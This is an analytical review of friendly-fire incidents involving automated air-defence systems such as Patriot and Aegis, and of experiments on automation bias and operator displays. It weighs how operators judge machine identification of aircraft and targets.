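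John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recounts that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft and the signals are more ambiguous. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator could influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

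The Army changed its mind during the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Bode and Watts cite official claims that Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but also a congressional report that put the overall rate below 9%. The Army nonetheless came to rely on automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

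### A Tornado labelled as a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

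The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The descending Tornado had met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which covered the many such missiles around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

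Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the navigator, who had checked his switches, could not have known. The battery might also have queried the aircraft in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

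The crew's query was a weaker check than it appeared, because the software had already treated the missing reply as one sign of a missile. When the operators queried the aircraft again, they got no reply because of the same broken transponder. Someone who knew that two Tornados were returning could have provided independent evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery.

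Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The board's estimate was about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from when the aircraft was classified to when it was destroyed. These figures may measure different things, since the longest includes the missile's flight. The board's figure is probably the best guide to the decision itself, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. A minute is long enough to ask a question over a working radio. Waiting might also have saved the aircraft, because the board thought the software would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

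The American inquiry blamed the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, crews kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This restored a kind of approval, but readying a launcher was also a way to prepare for an attack, and if the software already had a hostile track, that same action was the final consent to fire.

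On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference caused the radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile, a PAC-3, used its own seeker to look for the ballistic missile but found one of the F/A-18s instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

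The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different account from US Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also reported a missile. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not give details.

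The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. They may still describe the same order, since telling a battery in automatic mode to ready its launchers had the same effect as telling it to shoot. Hawley's version, unlike the official summary, explains how a missile aimed at a fast target could hit a slow jet. In either version, the agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed to the people in the command centre. Both batteries used the same type of system, so the same fault or interference could have caused the same error in both.

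An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, and Central Command decided against any discipline.

### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts all nine as successes.

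Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on roughly one sortie in 20,000. That would be a very low error rate for most purposes, but the share of wrong engagements was still high because there was only about one real missile for every 4,500 sorties. With nine real missiles, keeping friendly aircraft below 1% of engagements would have required the crews and software together to make no more than one such error in about 450,000 sorties.

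This is a more extreme form of the base-rate problem in the earlier calculation. A crew could usually trust a missile symbol in a heavy attack, but needed to check it much more in the crowded skies of 2003.

Bode and Watts report a third incident, on 25 March, in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 and the pilot fired on the battery. The Defense Science Board says the aircrew believed the battery was an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt.

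### What the two inquiries blamed

The British board examined one lost aircraft, while the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. The full American report is classified, so only its summary can be compared.

| Issue | British board of inquiry | Defense Science Board |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | Software, displays and operating methods suited heavy missile attacks, not skies full of friendly aircraft |
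| IFF | The Tornado had a fault, and the battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises |
| Communications | The battery's own equipment had not arrived | Air-defence systems did not reliably share or match their tracks |
| Crew | Trained to fire early and trust the system, with little practice on false alarms | Trained to trust largely automatic software |
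| Main remedies | Research into how the Tornado's IFF can fail, closer coordination between airspace planners and operations staff | Repair Mode 4, create safe return corridors, give operators more control |

They agree that crews trusted the software too much and knew too little about the aircraft around them, but their findings on IFF have different implications. If the Tornado's transponder failure was a rare event, it might be enough to check IFF after take-off and add a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, as the head of RAF Strike Command recommended after reviewing the board's work. But if Mode 4 often failed, as the Defense Science Board found, crews should never have treated the lack of a reply as strong evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

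The British findings also make it hard to blame the operators alone. The crew was fully trained by the Army's standards and followed the rules of engagement. Another crew that followed the same training would probably have fired too.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry reports, interviewing experts and watching Patriot crews train.

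They traced the problem to the system's design. Engineers had automated what they could and left operators to handle whatever the software could not. Nobody had worked out exactly what that would be, or whether a person could do it. As a result, the operators became supervisors with little to do until something went wrong.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes a Catch-22 in which the Army automates a task because it expects the machine to do it better than a person, then keeps a person there to notice when the machine is wrong.

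Training made this worse. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army did not include this in its training. Crews practised fixed drills, and units treated completing them as proof of readiness. Hawley quotes a description of the culture as one that rewarded "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army also put inexperienced people in important positions. Bode and Watts cite an account in which the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

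Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. This fits the Tornado case well, because the crew had the power to refuse but their training had given them little idea of when they should.

This explanation fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The commanders had already become more cautious, and the tactical director did not intend to fire. A clear display of each battery's mode, or separate commands for preparing and firing, might have helped more than better vigilance. Hawley was also looking back at accidents he had predicted, and hindsight can make accidents seem more inevitable than they were. Still, the Army's board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about the training.

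### What came of the fixes

Hawley's team mainly recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers really decided whether to fire, and that it train crews to a much higher standard. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, as well as exercises that put crews through confusing situations and events they hadn't been briefed on.

By December 2004 the Army had introduced satellite radio links for battalion headquarters and software that was better at classifying and matching tracks. It also tested a new Fire Coordination Center, a team at the battalion command post that would take over firing decisions from the two people in the van. It resembled the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers.

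Crews completed their scheduled training for a 2006 test without reaching the required standard. During the test, batteries lost tracks and network connections, and still engaged friendly aircraft far too often. Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the existing training prepared them for. According to Hawley, the formal request to release the software still barely addressed these problems.

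By 2017 Hawley thought the Army had at least accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees how to question a classification. But the courses were not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes kept happening in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

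### A study of 28 air-defence systems

Patriot could be an unusually bad case. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, to look at the wider pattern. The catalogue includes 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend larger areas and six designed against ballistic missiles. They recorded each system's history, upgrades and automated functions, using public sources such as company brochures, ministry statements, think-tank reports and news stories.

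They also used two rough measures of how much a person could contribute: how quickly the system can fire in automatic mode after detecting a target, and how many targets it can engage at once. Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly need about six seconds to fire. Russia's longer-range S-400 needs nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once.

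Alongside the catalogue, Bode and Watts studied four cases in detail: the Patriot shootdowns, Iran Air 655, PS752 and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014. They concluded that successive upgrades had turned operators from controllers into supervisors, and that in some decisions human control had become nominal. In their view, operators need to understand how the system chooses targets, where it fails and what is happening around it, and they need to be able to question its output. Bode and Watts argue that governments have quietly come to accept much less, which could weaken any standard of human control that the UN agrees on.

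The evidence for this has limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. Many technical details are secret, and manufacturers may exaggerate or play down what their products do. The rules crews operate under are mostly secret too, so an automatic mode listed in a brochure may rarely be used. The response times measure how fast a machine can fire, not how long a person has to decide. Patriot's automatic mode was very fast, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

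The case studies cannot show how often supervision fails, because Bode and Watts chose cases in which it had failed. They do compare the Vincennes with USS Sides, whose captain had the same radar data and held fire, but one comparison is not enough to show how often crews catch mistakes. They also mistakenly write that the Vincennes's instruments correctly showed the airliner descending, when the instruments showed it climbing. The study makes a good case that fast automatic modes are widespread, but it is weaker evidence that human control is usually nominal.

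### When there is no time to approve

Defenders of automatic modes argue that some missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each shot, and the Phalanx gun is their clearest example. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made anti-ship missiles, adding to fears that ships' existing defences reacted too slowly. The US Navy developed Phalanx in response, and more than 850 had been built by 2017.

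Suppose, for illustration, that a missile is flying towards a ship at 300 metres per second and the ship's gun can hit it only within two kilometres. The gun has less than seven seconds to destroy it. If an operator spends five seconds reading the display and approving the shot, less than two seconds remain. Requiring approval in this case would give the operator very little real choice and might lead to the loss of the ship.

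The crew can make a more useful decision earlier, by checking where friendly aircraft are and choosing whether to switch on the automatic mode. If another radar detects the same missile 25 kilometres away, they have about 80 seconds before impact, and intelligence may warn of an attack hours ahead. Lord Astor, answering for the British Ministry of Defence in 2014, said that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. In automatic mode, this can only mean authorising it in advance.

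Some opponents of autonomous weapons accept this arrangement. Bode and Watts quote the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as saying in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control. The campaign reasoned that these systems work within tight limits, attack munitions rather than people and allow a human to override them.

Strict approval rules can also make Patriot too slow to stop a missile. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile could arrive before the crew had permission to fire. No more missiles came, so the damage this delay might have caused is unknown. Hawley supports a high degree of automation against large missile attacks, in which operators who distrust the system and intervene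 too much could be overwhelmed.

Bode and Watts object that the demand for speed becomes self-fulfilling, because each faster system creates pressure for more automation. They have a point, but a navy cannot choose the speed of an enemy's missile. A better objection is that people apply the argument too broadly. Nine Iraqi missiles in 30 days were not a saturation attack, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had time to seek more information. Identification is also easier for Phalanx when a small object is racing towards a ship just above the water, whereas Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include an ordinary aircraft coming in to land.

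### USS Gettysburg in 2024

On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F that was returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The two aviators ejected and survived. The shootdown happened even though Gettysburg seemed to have much of what the Patriot crews had lacked. It was an Aegis cruiser with a full combat information centre, and it was operating with the carrier.

The ship also fired at a second returning jet. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, that missile passed close enough to shake the aircraft before falling into the sea. The carrier group had entered the Red Sea only seven days earlier and had first attacked the Houthis in Yemen a few hours before. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles, so the cruiser's crew had good reason to expect an attack.

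Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the Navy had a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw what was happening too late to use it.

The Navy put much of the blame on the ship's captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators found the decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information available to him. In the Tornado case, by contrast, both inquiries found that the crew had followed the rules.

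Investigators also found that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that day's strikes, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The Navy criticised the lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", crew members speaking up firmly when something seems wrong. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence news site, reports that faults in the ship's IFF and identification equipment also contributed to the decision to fire.

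The most obvious difference from 2003 was that a captain decided to fire, with a much larger team around him. Identification was still unreliable, and coordination with the aircraft's own commanders was still poor. The Army had hoped to make Patriot safer with something like a cruiser's combat information centre, but Gettysburg already had one, as did the Vincennes. Extra people help only if they have useful information and are willing to contradict the person in charge.

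The Tornado and the two downed F/A-18s were all on their way home. A returning aircraft often flies towards the base or ship that a missile crew is defending, and may be descending, so its course can look much like an attack. A current list of returning aircraft and a safe corridor for them would give the crew evidence that does not depend on how the track looks.

When the Navy announced its findings, Admiral James Kilby said the investigations reinforced the need to invest in people. Better training would help, but the reported equipment faults also need fixing. A single shootdown cannot show whether identification has improved or worsened overall since 2003, especially as the carrier group was facing an unusually intense series of attacks.

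### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

People also misidentify aircraft when no automatic firing mode is involved. On 2 March 2026 US Central Command announced that three American F-15s had been involved in a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait and that their pilots were safe. Reports have attributed the loss of the aircraft, all F-15Es, to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot.

If those reports are right, a human pilot chose to attack friendly aircraft three times. Requiring a human to fire each shot would not have prevented this, and the pilot could have carried an initial misidentification from one attack to the next. But fighter pilots rely on radar, IFF and information from controllers, so the error may not have been purely human. It matters greatly whether the pilot's displays marked the aircraft as hostile and whether anyone had told the pilot that American jets were nearby.

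## Experiments that changed the operator's display

After several of these shootdowns, investigators recommended changes to displays but could not rerun the accident to see whether a change would have prevented it. Experimenters can repeat the same events with different displays and count the mistakes. Most participants have not been weapons crews, and the tasks have involved naval simulations, a shooting game and tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The experiments also measure different things, and an officer who notices dangerous aircraft sooner will not necessarily hold fire when a machine labels an airliner hostile.

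### The Navy's new display after the Vincennes

The US Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme in response to the Vincennes shootdown. The programme first studied how a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf, work out what is happening around them (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996, *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*). In 87% of their exchanges on this question, the officers matched events to something they had encountered before, and in another 12% they put together a new explanation.

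In tests with the Navy's existing displays, experienced teams periodically lost awareness of the situation. They remembered climbing aircraft as descending, confused track 7003 with track 7033 and attached past events to the wrong track. They also kept their first assessment of a track regardless of new information. Investigators suspected that the Vincennes crew had made similar mistakes. Since other experienced teams made them in a simulator, the crew may not have been unusually careless.

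The researchers then built a display to make these mistakes less likely. They chose not to automate the decision, and mostly rearranged data that the ship's computers already held. The version they described in 1996 included:

- a side view of the selected track, which plotted its height against its distance from the ship and replayed its path so far;
- an arrow next to the altitude, showing whether it was rising, steady or falling;
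- a list of the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with missing information and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it;
- a timeline of the actions that the ship's orders called for, with those already taken marked.

The arrow does almost exactly what Admiral Crowe asked for in 1988. The list of evidence deals with a different weakness of the Vincennes displays, which kept the label "F-14" beside the track without showing the reasons for it.

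Eight experienced Navy teams tried an earlier version of the display in a simulated combat information centre. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new one added. All four scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which many tracks arrived in a short time, many of them ambiguous. At set moments the experimenters asked the teams which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

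With the new display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenarios. The difference was small late in the scenarios, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. The teams were also more likely to take defensive action in time against an imminent threat. They talked less overall and spent a smaller share of their talk clarifying a track's speed, height or IFF reply.

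These are useful gains, but Morrison and colleagues did not report whether the teams fired on fewer friendly or civilian aircraft, the kind of error that had led the Navy to start the programme. The officers rated the list of evidence highly for avoiding such mistakes, but they spent more time on the panels that showed a track's current data, its path and the ship's planned responses. When a threat seems close, an officer has the least time to read a list, even though the evidence against firing matters most then.

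The researchers could not tell which feature produced the gains because they did not have the resources to test the panels separately. They dropped one panel, which used coloured squares to show how well a track fitted the template of a known threat, because the officers did not like it or use it as intended.

In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe their plan for the programme's last study. They would give eight six-person teams both the new display and training in decision-making and teamwork, and compare them with eight teams that had neither. This comparison could show whether the display and training together improved performance, but not how much of any improvement came from the display. Five more teams used the display without the training, mainly so that the researchers could refine their procedure.

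### A friend-or-foe light and a map that lagged

In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011), Canadian defence researchers Bryant and Smith measured shots at the wrong people. Volunteers from a defence laboratory and local universities guarded a checkpoint in a simulation adapted from a commercial shooting game. Soldiers walked into view one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot the enemies and spare the friends. The volunteers could tell friend from enemy by weapon, uniform, way of walking and whether the soldier was aiming a rifle.

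In the first experiment, 24 people did this task in three ways. In one, they had no aid. In another, they could press a key to query the soldier in their sights, and a light on the rifle turned blue if he was friendly. In the third, they could call up a handheld map that showed each friendly soldier as a blue dot. With either aid, they shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friendly soldiers than they did without one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the light and the map.

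An aid can change how many friends people shoot, either by helping them tell friends from enemies or just by making them more or less willing to fire. Researchers separate these effects with signal detection theory, which uses the hit rate (the share of enemies a person shoots) and the false-alarm rate (the share of friends the person shoots). They convert each rate into its distance from 50% on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, then subtract the false-alarm value from the hit value to get the person's sensitivity. A sensitivity of zero means the person cannot tell friends from enemies.

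Suppose one soldier shoots 90% of enemies and 10% of friends, while another shoots 97% of enemies and 25% of friends. Both have a sensitivity of about 2.6, meaning they are equally good at telling friends from enemies. The second is more willing to fire, and so shoots two and a half times as many friends. In the experiment, both aids raised sensitivity, so the improvement did not come from caution alone.

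In a second experiment, also with 24 volunteers, Bryant and Smith tested what happens when the map is out of date. They delayed the blue dots by ten seconds, first without telling the volunteers and then after telling them. The volunteers still shot about as many enemies as with a live map, but they had become strongly inclined to fire and shot significantly more friends in both delayed rounds. Real tracking systems of the time typically lagged by several minutes.

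The warning's failure is surprising because the volunteers could have ignored the map and gone back to checking uniforms and weapons. Perhaps an empty patch of map was hard to disregard once they had learned to rely on it. The warning also did not show which friends had moved. With only a general notice that data may be late, an operator has a few seconds to work out where each person could be before deciding whether to shoot. A display could help by drawing a circle around each dot and widening it as the report ages. Bryant and Smith did not test this, and it would help only if the circles stayed small enough to leave some of the map clear.

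The comparison is slightly less certain because everyone did the unannounced delay before the announced one, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second result. Even so, this experiment gives little support for the claim that a written warning is an adequate remedy for stale data.

### Knowing how often the aid is wrong

The friend-or-foe light in the first experiment always lit up for a friend, but a real one stays dark for civilians and for friends whose transponder is broken, as the Tornado's probably was.

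Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people use an imperfect aid better if they know how reliable it is. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises their work for the Canadian defence laboratory. Participants used a simulated rifle-mounted aid, and some learned its true reliability. The researchers calculated how willing a person should be to fire, given the share of targets that were enemies and how serious each kind of mistake was, and compared this with what the participants did.

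People who did not know the aid's reliability had trouble estimating it from experience. They tended to trust an aid they believed was reliable, and to use an aid they trusted, but their beliefs were often wrong. People who knew its reliability trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately.

One likely reason the reliability figure helped, while the warning about the delayed map did not, is that operators could use the figure directly. Someone who knows that many friends fail to answer can demand more evidence before shooting at anyone who does not answer. The warning about the map did not provide a rule like this.

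Even a correct figure can mislead when it is used in a new place, because of the base-rate problem described earlier. The next table shows the chance that a soldier who does not answer the query is an enemy. It uses invented numbers and assumes that enemies never answer and that there are no civilians.

| Share of soldiers who are enemies | 10% of friends fail to answer | 30% of friends fail to answer |
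|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 77% |
| 10% | 53% | 27% |

Civilians make silence an even weaker sign of an enemy, because they carry no transponders. If a crowd of 100 contains 10 enemies, 50 friends and 40 civilians, and 10% of the friends fail to answer, then 55 people are silent and only 10 of them (18%) are enemies. The display therefore needs to show how reliable a particular answer is in the present surroundings, which a single accuracy figure from the manufacturer's tests does not show.

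In a further experiment, published in 2011, Neyedli and colleagues compared ways of showing reliability, including a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell and a display that showed reliability as a proportion. According to Bryant's summary, participants told friends from enemies better with the fading graphic. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability, so they didn't have to look in two places.

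These displays all require someone to know the reliability in advance. Neither the Tornado's navigator nor the Patriot crew could see that the aircraft's transponder had probably lost power. A symbol that fades according to the average failure rate would have looked the same that night as on any other.

### Confidence scores, highlights and explanations

Image-recognition software often attaches a confidence score to each object it labels. Unlike a reliability figure, this score usually varies from one object to the next. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) had 41 people look for targets with advice from an imperfect aid. The aid was either an "expert" or a "novice", and its stated confidence was 25%, 50% or 75%. People were more willing to comply with the highly confident expert.

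That is the right response if the aid is correct about three times in four when it displays 75% confidence. Software can easily be less accurate than its scores suggest. It might give a high score to a farm truck that looks like a launcher from above. A false target with a high score is more dangerous than one with no score, because the operator has an extra reason to approve it. Developers should check how often the software is correct at each confidence level, in the place where it will operate, before crews see the scores.

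Software can draw a box around a suspected vehicle or shade the part of an image that led to its conclusion. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 user studies from fields such as medicine and education. They report that tired users searching through images and text may look only at what the software has highlighted. A box around a suspected tank can make the tank easier to check, but it may also draw attention away from an ambulance beside it or a second tank that the software missed.

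The evidence on explanations is mixed. Some studies found that people considered a recommendation for longer when the system showed evidence against it, while others found that this only added to their mental workload. Descriptions of a model's training data and known weaknesses reduced over-reliance in some studies and made no difference in others. Ziadeh and Knoche think the type of task explains part of the disagreement, because an account of how the model works is more useful to people who have to judge a prediction from many variables than to people who can check an answer by looking at the picture or text themselves.

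Showing the recommendation later seems more promising. Several studies in the survey found that people relied more on the machine when they saw its answer before forming their own. Those who made up their minds before consulting the machine made more accurate decisions. An interface could therefore show an analyst the unlabelled image for a few seconds before adding the software's label. An analyst looking at a parked truck could usually spare those seconds, though a crew facing an incoming missile could not.

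*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) concerns fighter pilots who direct uncrewed combat aircraft. Trust affects whether people use an aid, but a pilot's trust does not by itself show whether the pilot would notice a wrong target.

### The effort of saying no

An operator may also let an error through because rejecting it takes more work than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to decide whether the figure above each table, attributed to an AI, was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

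Half the participants could reject a figure with one click. To reject one, the other half also had to find and type in the correct value. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. Participants who had to supply a value accepted more of the wrong figures and rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, or about one more correct table for every seven people. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors such as age and time spent.

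The extra work therefore made people less inclined to object, without making them clearly better or worse at the task. With emissions data, wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting may matter about equally. In an attack, wrongly accepting a target can kill a civilian, while wrongly rejecting one often means only that the attacker must look again. When the target is an incoming missile, wrongly rejecting it is the worse error. A designer has to decide which error matters more before deciding which button should be easier to press.

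For most attacks on the ground, this favours a "hold fire" button that works immediately and does not require a reason. Commanders who want a record of the reasons can collect it afterwards. Alternatively, the interface could require a short reason for both approving an attack and holding fire, so that neither choice is easier. The earlier flight-simulation study gives some support for requiring reasons, since people made fewer errors when they had to justify their decisions.

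The participants caught some kinds of error much more often than others.

| What the AI's figure looked like | Share of people who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong because of a misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Wrong because it came from another year or category in the table | about 77% |
| Wrong under the definitions that participants had to apply | 31% |
| Correct, but only under a technical rule about electricity emissions | 21% |

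These results come from only a few tables, so the percentages would change with other examples, but the pattern is important for weapons. People were fairly good at comparing a number with the evidence but bad at applying a rule to that evidence, even though Beck and colleagues explained the rules in a tutorial and repeated the definitions on every screen. A clearer picture helps an operator see that a vehicle is a truck, but it may do little to help them judge whether the truck is a lawful target.

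A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect on how careful people were. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, which suggests that a few early mistakes do not necessarily make people check later answers more closely. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among people surveyed a week earlier, sceptics caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall.

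People can also override an AI too often. In the experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI's recommendations were 85% accurate. Those whom the experimenters had made more concerned about their image followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They replaced them with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. A commander who praises operators for overruling the machine may increase the number of rejections without making them more accurate.

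The effort of objecting also matters when comparing approval mode with veto mode. Ziadeh and Knoche describe a standard ten-level scale of automation, on which approval mode is level 5 and veto mode is level 6. They found that experiments had tested systems that automate a whole analysis and leave users to accept or reject the result only at level 4, where the computer makes a suggestion, and level 5, where it waits for approval. Those experiments therefore do not show how many more errors people would miss in veto mode.

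Veto mode may let more mistakes through, because objecting is the only response that takes effort. Beck and colleagues found that a little extra typing reduced objections even with no time limit. But operators can also approve without checking properly, as Olson and Sarter found with their pilots. A direct comparison would need to keep the crew, targets and time limit the same in both modes and change only what happens when the operator does not respond. Without that comparison, the case for approval mode rests mainly on what happens when the operator is distracted or the link fails.

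### From the laboratory to a missile crew

Experts may be less prone to automation bias than paid online workers. Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, though they list one of the nine twice. All four studies that did not find it used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the studies that did find it used paid online workers, who had little reason to care about the answer and could earn more by working quickly. When experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

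This is encouraging, but military crews may still be prone to automation bias. The Patriot crews were trained to trust the system. Experience helps most when people have evidence to apply it to. Doctors in these studies could usually look at the patient's data themselves, whereas a Patriot operator saw a symbol that the software had already classified.

The mix of friends and enemies also differed. Bryant and Smith matched each enemy with a friend on the same path, so their volunteers saw about equal numbers of each. The Patriot crews in Iraq encountered far fewer real missiles than friendly aircraft. People who rarely see a true target may become slow to react to one, or may expect an attack so strongly that they mistake an ordinary aircraft for a target. A short experiment with many enemies cannot show which will happen after weeks on watch.

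Fear is even harder to reproduce. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions mentioned a general threat, they wrongly identified friends and neutral people as hostile slightly more often, though the effect was marginal. They did not become significantly better at recognising real enemies. The reservists had only read a line of text and were in no danger. The warnings that the Vincennes crew had received, and the gunfire around them, probably had a far stronger effect.

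For these reasons, the direction of a result is more likely to carry over than its size. Live information from a separate source, such as a friendly unit's transponder or position report, has the best support because it reduced mistaken shootings in a direct test. The evidence for showing a track's history and trend is good but less direct, since TADMUS tested those features as part of a larger display. Reliability figures are worth showing beside the label they describe if someone keeps them up to date. Confidence scores and highlighted regions are riskier because they can make a wrong answer more persuasive without giving the operator anything new to check it against.

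## An aircraft identification test on cadets and the public

Few experiments on automation bias have used a military task, and even fewer have used military personnel. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a 2022 test in which 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice that was often wrong. In May 2025, Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public of similar age and education. Military education may be the reason, but the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, which could explain part of the difference.

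### One round of the test

Participants first learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by three features: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

Ten test rounds followed. In each, the participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy. A message then gave the opinion of a team member, who was either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst". The message also described the team member as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still going through it. The participant then saw a reminder of their first answer and gave a final one.

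In the first five rounds, the visible features were enough to work out the answer. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice against the picture.

The experimenters varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, the participant read that the team could not get in touch, and the first answer stood. The experimenters assigned conditions at random, so a participant could get different ones in different rounds.

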